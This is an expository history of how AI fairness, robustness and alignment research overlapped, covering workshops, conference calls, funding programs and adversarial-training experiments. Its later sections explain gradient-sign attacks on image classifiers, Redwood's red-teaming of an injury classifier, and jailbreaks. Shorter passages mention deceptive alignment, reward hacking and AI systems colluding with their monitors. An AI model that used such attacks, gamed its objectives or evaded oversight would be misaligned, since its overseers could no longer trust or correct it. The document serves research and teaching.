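The 2017 edition of ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* asked researchers to account for the "complex human factors" that affect whether anyone can meaningfully monitor an AI system. Raji and Dobbe later found that *Concrete Problems* had overlooked much the same factors, so at least some people in the reliability group had noticed the problem before the Uber crash.

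### SafeML 2019

The most deliberate attempt to bring the groups together was SafeML, a workshop organized around specification, robustness and assurance. It was held in New Orleans in May 2019 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Four of the eight organizers were from DeepMind. The organizers included Krakovna, Silvia Chiappa, who had published on fairness, and Andrew Trask, who worked on privacy. Weller was an organizer again.

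The call for papers for ICLR's *SafeML2019* included the fairness question of how to keep historical prejudice and badly collected data from shaping a system. The invited talks were balanced, with Hadfield-Menell speaking about value alignment, Ian Goodfellow about adversarial examples, and Cynthia Rudin about interpretable models. Rudin argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones.

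The accepted papers were much less balanced:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |
| **Total** | **35** |

Krakovna attributes the imbalance to what people submitted, since half the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples. The location probably mattered, because the two papers that started the work on adversarial images, by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, had appeared at ICLR, so researchers on the subject were already there. Fairness researchers could publish in FAT\*'s reviewed proceedings, while SafeML offered them a poster and no proceedings. They may have had a better place to publish, so the count of two fairness papers is weak evidence that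 they disliked the idea of a common field.

The long-term papers were a mixed group. One of them, by David Krueger and colleagues, is about distribution shift that the system itself causes. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early every morning, because the answer is then easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues produced this kind of behavior in experiments and found a way to avoid it.

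Another, by Ryan Carey, tested quantilization, an idea that came from Jessica Taylor at MIRI. An ordinary optimizer takes whichever action scores best, so it will find any flaw in the scoring. A quantilizer starts from some trusted source of ordinary behavior, such as what people usually do, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$ of it, and picks at random from that. If ordinary behavior exploits a flaw with probability $p$, the quantilizer does so with probability

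$$p_{\text{quantilizer}} \le \frac{p}{q}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $q$ is 10%, for example, the chance is at most 1 in 1,000. Carey altered three standard test games so that the visible reward differed from the true one. The quantilizer earned more true reward than either ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation did.

The other three papers covered handing risky decisions to an advisor, avoiding catastrophes in unfamiliar environments, and a proposal to require AI companies to buy oversight from government-supervised private regulators.

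The workshop's panels discussed where the fields overlapped. Their main conclusion was that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. Like *Concrete Problems*, they linked reward hacking to adversarial examples, so they thought work on robustness could contribute to alignment. But they warned that similar problems might need different solutions, because a fix for a present-day system might not be general enough to help with value alignment. The research priorities panel wanted more realistic threat models for adversarial examples, more input from social scientists on definitions of fairness, and harder test environments for alignment. One suggestion was to have a system build new structures in the video game Minecraft without touching existing ones.

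About 100 people came, a good turnout for a workshop, but FAT\* organizers had expected more than four times as many at their conference the year before.

### New venues, and who they joined together

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also started in 2018, as a small gathering alongside the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Submissions rose from 162 in the first year to 468 in 2024 and 748 in 2025, when the organizers accepted 238, according to the program guide (AIES, 2025). Kush Varshney of IBM, who had used "trustworthy machine learning" as a broad heading in his 2019 article, was one of the 2025 conference chairs.

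AIES accepts alignment research in principle. Its 2026 call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), lists "scalable oversight" alongside fairness and explainability, ten years after *Concrete Problems* brought the term to machine learning researchers. But listing the topic doesn't mean the conference has many papers on it. The 2025 talks were on subjects such as bias, power and the workplace, and the session with alignment in its title was "Alignment with Whom?". That question is about whose values a system should follow, while most technical alignment research is about how to make a system follow any given values.

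In 2022 NeurIPS hosted a workshop on ML safety, which used the four areas of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Its organizers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to explicitly discuss existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained well how their work related to such risks. Robustness researchers could now win money for writing about a subject that the organizers of the 2016 reliability workshops had left out of their calls, though winning didn't necessarily mean they were worried about it.

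The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which began in 2023, did more to connect the older strands with one another. IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists developing a "unified, coherent scientific community" among the conference's aims. Security researchers did much to shape the conference. The 2026 topic list in IEEE SaTML's *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* starts with attacks and defenses, and puts fairness and interpretability in a single entry. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) names Konrad Rieck, who leads a research group on machine learning and security, as one of the program chairs.

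The name of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) refers to both communities. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, helped found it. Its first conference was in February 2025 at the OECD in Paris, just before a government summit on AI. Attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants submitted a statement of interest or an abstract, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The foundation ICT4Peace, which took part, reports that the participants were a mix of academics, companies, officials and civil society groups.

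The second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. It also gained formal proceedings through AAAI Press, which help academics justify attending. Large attendance doesn't show that the communities mixed, though. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel with talks on human rights, AI governance and democratic values, topics that would have fit easily into an AI ethics conference.

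### What the conferences now accept

By 2026 several conferences covered subjects from both sides. Even FAccT, the successor to FAT\*, listed value alignment among its topics. FAccT (2024) explained that it had lengthened its list of topics to serve its "big tent" vision. AAAI had set up a special track for alignment papers, and the 2025 track filled a 586-page proceedings volume (AAAI, 2025).

| Call for papers | Fairness | Robustness | Alignment or safety |
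|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT, 2027 | "Algorithmic fairness and bias" | "AI red teaming and adversarial testing" | "Value alignment and human feedback"; "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" |
| ICML, 2026 | Under "trustworthy machine learning" | Under "trustworthy machine learning" | "Safety", under "trustworthy machine learning" |
| AAAI (2026), alignment track for 2027 | No topic of its own | "Robustness and security" | The whole track |

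FAccT excludes work that is "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" or that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing. An experiment showing that an existing model deceives its users could be accepted if the paper dealt with the social consequences, but a mathematical argument about a future superintelligence almost certainly couldn't. FAccT's 2025 call for papers invited "Technical approaches to AI safety", but by the 2027 call "technical" had become "sociotechnical", a word for work that treats people and institutions as part of the system.

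The conference also accepts relatively few papers about building systems. FAccT (2026) reports a record 985 submissions for 2026, of which 325 were accepted. Of the accepted papers, 115 were mainly about evaluation, 78 about people's experiences with computer systems, and only 32 about developing or deploying systems. Evaluation is probably the easiest area for an alignment researcher to enter, since both groups now spend much of their time testing models that somebody else built.

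Reviewers for AAAI's alignment track consider whether a paper places itself within the field of alignment and discusses earlier work there. A robustness researcher can meet this condition by reading and citing the alignment literature, and work on robustness is welcome in the track. An AAAI alignment volume includes a paper on explaining image classifiers by their parts. Fairness is the one strand without a keyword, although the call for the 2026 conference from AAAI (2025) includes the question of how to involve affected people in choosing the values an AI system follows, a familiar concern in AI ethics. The same call also has an entry on superintelligence.

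The main machine learning conferences now group safety with older topics from trustworthy machine learning. ICML treats safety as one part of trustworthy machine learning, and ICLR's 2027 list puts it with fairness and privacy under "societal considerations". Organizers use these categories to find suitable reviewers, so a shared category is weak evidence that authors read one another's work.

Workshops are better evidence of shared work, because someone has to choose to organize them. In 2026 the sixth edition of a series of fairness workshops took alignment as its subject. Tang (2026), in *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop*, asks for papers on fairness in the procedures developers use to align models, including how they learn people's preferences, and on trade-offs between fairness and alignment. Another workshop at the same conference, *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, aimed for models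 that are "interpretable, robust, and aligned". At ICML that year, the AI4GOOD workshop aimed to connect the AI safety community with people working on social good and on policy. ICML (2026) lists it beside workshops on the safety and failures of AI agents. SafeML's organizers had wanted such a mixture in 2019, but by 2026 the groups also had the same models to study.

### Five people who crossed over

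Jacob Steinhardt is the clearest link between the early workshops and later alignment research. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* while at Stanford, helped organize both of the 2016 reliability workshops, and had moved to Berkeley by the time he co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*. There he and Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, supervised Dan Hendrycks, who went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. In 2023 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Hendrycks's own summary of the paper he wrote with colleagues, so exchange between the groups sometimes went through the ethics community's outlets too.

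**Dylan Hadfield-Menell** kept working on nearly the same subject while the terms used in conference titles changed. In 2016 he, Russell and two colleagues published a paper in which a robot learns what a person wants from demonstrations the person designs to teach it. He also organized a workshop that year with "reliable" in its title. By 2025 he was at MIT and co-chairing AAAI's track with "alignment" in its title.

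**Catherine Olsson**, then a Google Brain researcher in machine learning security, was on SafeML's list of speakers and panelists. The year before, she had written a paper on adversarial examples with Goodfellow, Nicholas Carlini, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others. By 2022 she was at Anthropic, studying what happens inside language models.

**Nicholas Carlini** became known for breaking other people's defenses against adversarial examples. He was at Google when he worked on *Unsolved Problems* with Hendrycks and others, and he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025.

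**Zico Kolter** of Carnegie Mellon worked on defenses with mathematical guarantees. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. He was also a program chair of AAAI's 2025 conference, which included the alignment track.

These careers show that researchers could move between the groups and bring their skills with them. Carlini, for example, could keep attacking models after he changed employers. The careers also fit the SafeML figures, since three of the five people came from work on adversarial examples and none is mainly known for fairness research.

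These five people are included because they moved between the groups, so their careers can't show how common such moves were. People who spent the decade at FAccT or on image classifiers don't appear here. Starting from the organizers and speakers of safety workshops also makes it easy to miss fairness researchers who later joined a company's safety team. A new job doesn't reveal a person's reasons either, since someone can join Anthropic out of concern about catastrophe or because the company has interesting models and pays well. Co-authorship records are a better guide to how separate the groups were, because they include the people who never moved.

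## Who paid for the work, and what did they want from it?

Open Philanthropy gave grants to researchers who studied adversarial examples, and paid for them out of its program on the risks of advanced AI. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Catherine Olsson assessed grants like these at Open Philanthropy before she joined Anthropic. Governments paid for similar research for different reasons. Companies probably outspent both, but they rarely publish what they spend.

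### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), nearly 300 teams applied for a first round of grants. FLI chose 37 to share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

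Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of that. Its staff had read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisors, and concluded that Musk's share would leave good proposals unfunded. They considered this the first call for proposals explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, so they also wanted the academics who applied to feel that it was worth their time. With low confidence, they favored transparency, robustness to changes of context and well-calibrated uncertainty, all of which people in trustworthy machine learning were already studying.

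The winners proposed a mix of projects. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, while Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted robots to explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, who helped run the first reliability workshop the following year, proposed systems that detect when they can't cope with a new situation. Open Philanthropy would have liked more work on deep learning. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had discouraged some strong institutions.

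One example of the recipients' work is a talk at an FLI workshop, *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2016). *Alternative Specifications* starts from the usual assumption that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on, and links the failure of that assumption to the "long-term risks of AI". Even if a model is wrong on only 1% of inputs, an agent searching for the highest score, or an attacker searching for the lowest, may be led straight to those inputs.

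Their first remedy is a model that can answer "don't know". Many different models may fit the training data perfectly, and it would be slow to check whether they all agree on a new question. So the method picks two at random and answers only if those two agree. The team tried this on geography questions, such as the population of Texas. Their second remedy, which also appears in *Concrete Problems*, is to estimate a model's error rate from unlabeled data. Apart from the remarks about agents and long-term risk, the slides would suit a statistics seminar, and in them the team traces the "don't know" idea back to 1970.

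### Seventeen grants for robustness

Open Philanthropy's own robustness grants began with a $100,000 gift to Stanford for Dan Boneh, a computer security professor, and his student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy thought that Tramèr was already doing excellent work, and that machine learning security would be very important for AI safety because it tests a model's worst behavior rather than its average. It called the gift a "small nudge" and expected extra money to move the field in a direction it liked.

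Larger grants followed, often for early-career researchers. A few had a slightly broader purpose, such as Robin Jia's, which also covered distribution shift, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. The grants supported particular researchers more than their universities. When Chaowei Xiao moved to Wisconsin, the remaining $180,707 of his grant went with him, according to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*.

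| Researcher | University | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
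| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie (first grant) | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
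| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie (second grant) | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan (as a postdoc) | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total** | | **$6,706,648** | |

The total is probably low, because some broader grants also paid for robustness research. The largest easily identified one was a $1,111,000 grant to Berkeley in December 2019. It let Jacob Steinhardt fund students working on robustness, value learning and other subjects, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The table also leaves out the $2,351 that Open Philanthropy paid to cover computing costs for Steinhardt and three others, who were studying attacks that a model's designers hadn't foreseen.

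In April 2022 Open Philanthropy spent more than twice the table's total in a single round. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists about two dozen recipients who shared $14,459,002. They included Dylan Hadfield-Menell and several professors known for language work, such as Dan Klein and Yoav Artzi. Projects now had to involve deep learning, which had been scarce among the 2015 winners. Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals on measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful. Robustness could fit under those topics but wasn't listed as one.

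In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The call covered 21 research areas in five categories: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehavior by language models, model transparency, theoretical work on when a system deserves trust, and alternative ways to reduce risk. By then, "adversarial" covered much more than altered photographs. The category included jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and tests of whether safeguards still work when the model itself is trying to get around them.

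### Public money for explanations, defenses and fairness

Government programs were often larger. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a program on explainable AI in 2016, and journalists put its cost at around $70 million. DARPA wanted intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous systems to know when to trust a model. One Oregon State University team, which included Dietterich, received $6.5 million, nearly as much as all seventeen robustness grants in the table combined.

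In 2019 DARPA began a second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, to find defenses that would work against many kinds of attack. Hiding a vehicle from a classifier with a few stickers would be a military problem whether or not anyone built a superintelligence. The NSF's center at Penn State also had about $10 million over five years for this kind of security research. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding a subject that the government already supported, which makes it harder to credit any particular result to Open Philanthropy's money.

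Fairness researchers had their own program. From 2019 the NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. The NSF chose the winners, but Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Nature* that companies shouldn't shape public research on how to govern their own products. At the time, Amazon was disputing an audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which had found that Amazon's face analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Leaving the selection to the NSF removed the most direct form of influence, but researchers could still hesitate to criticize a company that might fund them again.

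### A safety program at the NSF

The AI safety community came closest to directing public money through NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program (2023), which offered $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, described the call for proposals as the outcome of a year of negotiation and called Open Philanthropy's support "essential" (*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*).

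Parts of the call show the influence of alignment research. The failures it aimed to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the usual description of reward hacking. It also invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of models to find behavior that outside testing would miss. But the NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, probably because it already funded that elsewhere. Much of the work in the table above would not have qualified without a change of emphasis.

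The NSF also excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks. The LessWrong post described this as ruling out research that makes AI much more capable, a common worry in the AI safety community. One reader correctly replied that the wording was narrower. A tool that reveals how a model works could qualify even if it was mostly useful for building stronger models.

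NSF then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most were about robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning with mathematical guarantees. One was for a monitor that steps in when a self-driving car or home robot is about to do something unsafe, and another was for a way to find rare traffic situations in which driving software fails. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI. In one of them, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois promised to prevent bias and discrimination and to align AI with human values.

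Control engineers have used "safety" for decades to mean that a system stays out of dangerous states, and they know how to produce the precise guarantees the call asked for, so the outcome isn't evidence that anybody misused the money. It does suggest that a funder who pays for work under a broad label should expect much of the money to go to the people already best at writing proposals under that label.

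### The grant terminations of 2025

Public funding for fairness research became much less secure in April 2025, when the NSF began to cancel grants it had already awarded. This followed an executive order from President Trump against diversity programs. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) puts the first round of cancellations at about $328 million, while the science magazine Eos reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, put it at $233 million. The estimates may differ because some include money the universities had already spent.

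By late May the NSF had terminated more than 1,700 grants. According to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), 800 of them came from the directorate for science education and nearly 300 from the one for social, behavioral and economic sciences.

None of these counts shows how much fairness research in machine learning was lost. *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, mentions the closest case, a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. Fairness researchers often work with social scientists and run projects to widen access to computing, so the cuts probably hit them harder than researchers who study attacks on image classifiers. This is an inference from the subjects the administration targeted, and a proper answer would require going through the terminated awards one by one.

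### What companies spent

No large AI company regularly publishes separate spending figures for its research on fairness, robustness and alignment, and any such figures would depend heavily on what the company counted. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, is both alignment research and product development. Finding jailbreaks makes a model safer and also helps the company avoid embarrassment.

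Promises of computing power are a partial substitute. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI also offered $10 million in outside grants, which is more than all the robustness grants in the table combined but very little compared with the cost of training its models.

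Some companies also cut their ethics and fairness teams. Twitter laid off most of its machine learning ethics team in late 2022, and Microsoft closed an ethics and society team a few months later, though it kept a separate office of responsible AI. Both were making wider layoffs at the time, so these cuts are only moderate evidence that the companies had lost interest in the subject.

Company money also reached universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with tobacco companies that had paid for research on smoking. They found that at four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had taken money from big technology companies. This suggests that most academics in a position to study AI companies had had some financial tie to one. It doesn't prove that the money changed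 anyone's conclusions, and many harsh critics of these companies have worked for them.

### Funding in 2026

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $4 billion in grants across all its causes since 2014, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. Ohio State faculty have received over $800,000 for research on problems such as AI systems that collude with the software meant to monitor them. In Canada, two professors received $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). These grants are about the size of the earlier robustness grants, but the subject has moved to agents that carry out tasks.

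The US government's main new program is AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF announced in June 2026. It covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, the areas named in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Fairness isn't among them. Universities will lead projects of up to a year, with $750,000 to $3 million for each, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). One project for each of the program's 15 research challenges would cost between $11 million and $45 million.

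DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), uses a lot of alignment vocabulary. It attributes many AI failures to "goal misspecification" and to "goal misgeneralization", where a skill learned in training goes badly wrong in a new situation. It asks for secure enclosures for AI agents on the assumption that the agents may not be trustworthy. Ten years earlier, DARPA had mostly wanted models that could explain themselves to users. But the purpose is still military, and the guide aims to help secure American "AI dominance", which many people who worry about catastrophic risk would regard as part of the danger.

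DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them. This is convincing for systems that must keep secrets at different classification levels apart, but less so for interpretability in general, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all funded research on it. Eight leading AI companies took part in the workshop that helped set the challenges. Their involvement makes the results more likely to be useful on real models, but it also makes it more likely that the public will pay for research the companies would have done anyway.

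DARPA's web page *AI Forge* reports that universities sent nearly 130 responses to the program's first request for information. In 2026 the Pentagon also advertised the request to the AI safety community through a LessWrong post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. In 2023 that community had needed a year of negotiation and $5 million to get a public program started.

### Did the money change the research?

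Much of the funding probably changed how the work was described more than the work itself. Open Philanthropy called the research "a means to improve AI safety" in its summaries of at least 12 of the 17 robustness grants, but that was the funder's reason, and a recipient could have had a different one. Madry, Song and Wagner were established researchers with other funding. A grant of $330,000 over three years comes to $110,000 a year, and Xie's second grant, of $114,000, covered salaries and other costs for two graduate students. Grants of that size can add a project to a professor's lab without changing the lab's direction.

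Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winners of the 2015 round would have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would have. It cared as much about building a field, and didn't want good applicants to come away discouraged.

The effect on younger people was probably larger, because a student choosing a subject has less to give up than a professor who already has one. Funders openly aimed to influence younger researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records a $1.5 million grant to Percy Liang that was meant partly to "build a pipeline" of younger alignment researchers. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the managers of a fund for reducing long-term risks hoped that a new academic safety lab would attract junior researchers and change the thinking of senior ones. Open Philanthropy also paid for fellowships, including one for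 Adam Gleave, a Berkeley student who worked on both adversarial robustness and value learning, the kind of combination the funders wanted to see more of. He may well have chosen it without their support, since Berkeley already had people working on both.

A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whose later papers moved toward alignment. FLI's 2015 round, which funded 37 of nearly 300 applicants, would suit this well, but Open Philanthropy says it can't share the rejected proposals.

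The terminations had a more obvious effect, since projects that lose funding usually shrink or stop. They also gave researchers a new reason to change how they describe their work. Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI. She received no official explanation but suspected that the word "misinformation" in the abstract was the reason. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a terminated grant whose text mentioned the "diversity" of certain cells. If officials were choosing which grants to terminate by their vocabulary, a fairness researcher could protect a project by describing it as work on reliability or robustness. Anyone who later counted grants by keyword would then overestimate how much fairness research had disappeared.

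## What did alignment research take from adversarial robustness?

Most of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants went to people who studied how to fool image classifiers. Alignment researchers wanted the general method from this work, which is to search for a model's worst behavior and train it away. Few of them were worried about misclassified images. Later they also adopted a technique from computer security, deliberately planting a hidden flaw in a model.

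### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues had traced adversarial examples to tiny changes that add up across a linear model's inputs. If an attacker changes each input $i$, which has weight $w_i$, by an amount $\delta_i$ no larger than $\epsilon$, the score shifts by

$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i \;\le\; \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A linear model's score rises most when every input change is as large as allowed and has the same sign as its weight, and it falls most when every change has the opposite sign. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and each change limited to $\epsilon = 0.01$, each input shifts the score by only 0.001, but together they shift it by 1.0. If the model approves any application that scores above zero, changes that lower the score can take an application from 0.4 to −0.6, so the model rejects it.

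Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each of the 1,000 inputs moves up or down at random, the score typically shifts by about $0.001\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.03$. The attacker's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 30 here and 1,000 for a model with a million inputs.

A neural network has no single list of weights, but an attacker can calculate how fast the penalty $\ell$ for a wrong answer rises as each pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raised the penalty:

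$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big)$$

This takes one quick calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues needed a slow search for each image. Changing the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from black to white left them easy for people to read, but one network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The attack works, and the arithmetic behind it shows how small changes can add up, but this probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and the explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

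### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training takes the ordinary training formula and replaces the penalty on each example with the worst penalty an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)$$

The condition under "max" means that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. In practice, training is a loop:

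1. Take a batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. Hold the model fixed and search for the allowed change to each example that raises the penalty most.
3. Give the altered example its original label, since a slightly altered 3 is still a 3.
4. Adjust the model to lower the penalty on the altered examples. (Goodfellow and colleagues gave the unaltered examples half the weight.)
5. Go back to the start and search again, because the old changes may no longer fool the updated model.

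In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training a network on digits altered to fool it cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. The improved network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers on the altered digits.

Two steps in adversarial training are easy for small changes to images and hard for almost everything else. The search for altered inputs has to find something close to the worst case, or the model only learns to resist weak attacks. Someone also has to know the right answer for each altered input. Both steps became harder when alignment researchers tried the method.

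Researchers had reasons to study adversarial examples even without an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Nicholas Carlini wrote with Goodfellow, Madry and others, gives security as one reason to study defenses. Another is that a classifier can be more accurate than people on unaltered inputs and still do worse than an uninformed person when someone changes the inputs slightly. On this view, robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

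### Redwood's injury classifier

A spam filter that works 99.9% of the time is very good, but an AI system that can take irreversible actions might do permanent damage the one time it fails. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, improves average behavior on familiar inputs but gives no good guarantee about the worst case.

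Paul Christiano proposed training an adversary to find inputs that would make a system act catastrophically. This drops the limit on pixel changes common in adversarial robustness research, so any input could cause a failure. But testers may be unable to create the situation in which a system would misbehave. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes letting the adversary describe such a situation instead of creating it, while overseers examine the model's internals to judge what it would do there.

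Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried the basic idea on a harmless task that Christiano had suggested. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system that would continue a story without introducing an injury to any character. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury and blocked it if the estimate was too high. The researchers used an injury that the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

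The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier rated as safe, which produced 1,492 training snippets. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the team kept the 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still rated as safe. For the third, the team built the attackers a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 snippets. The highlighting is a saliency map, a method from explainability research.

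| Measure | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |

The final classifier took twice as long to break, but a contractor with the tool could still break it in under half an hour. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text, where the miss rate was already very low because the team had set a strict threshold, blocking any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, yet human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. This worked because a story can continue in many ways. A system that has to give one particular answer couldn't reject so many harmless outputs and still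 be useful.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure rare failures. Ziegler and colleagues labeled 100,033 snippets to find those 2,447 injuries. Two misses out of 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, which is a very wide range for a system whose first failure could be a disaster.

Some evidence suggested that the remaining failures were milder. A researcher rated ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each came from. The worst one that got past the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst one for the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died, by having him appear in the afterlife. But when members of the team used the tool themselves, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had.

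Redwood later said its first announcement of the results had been too positive. Its researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to spot the contractors' style. They also came to think they had chosen the wrong kind of task, since the classifier often failed because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. Alignment researchers worry mostly about systems that understand the situation and do harm anyway. A larger model would misunderstand fewer sentences, but that wouldn't reveal much about whether a system would knowingly do harm.

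### Beating a superhuman Go program

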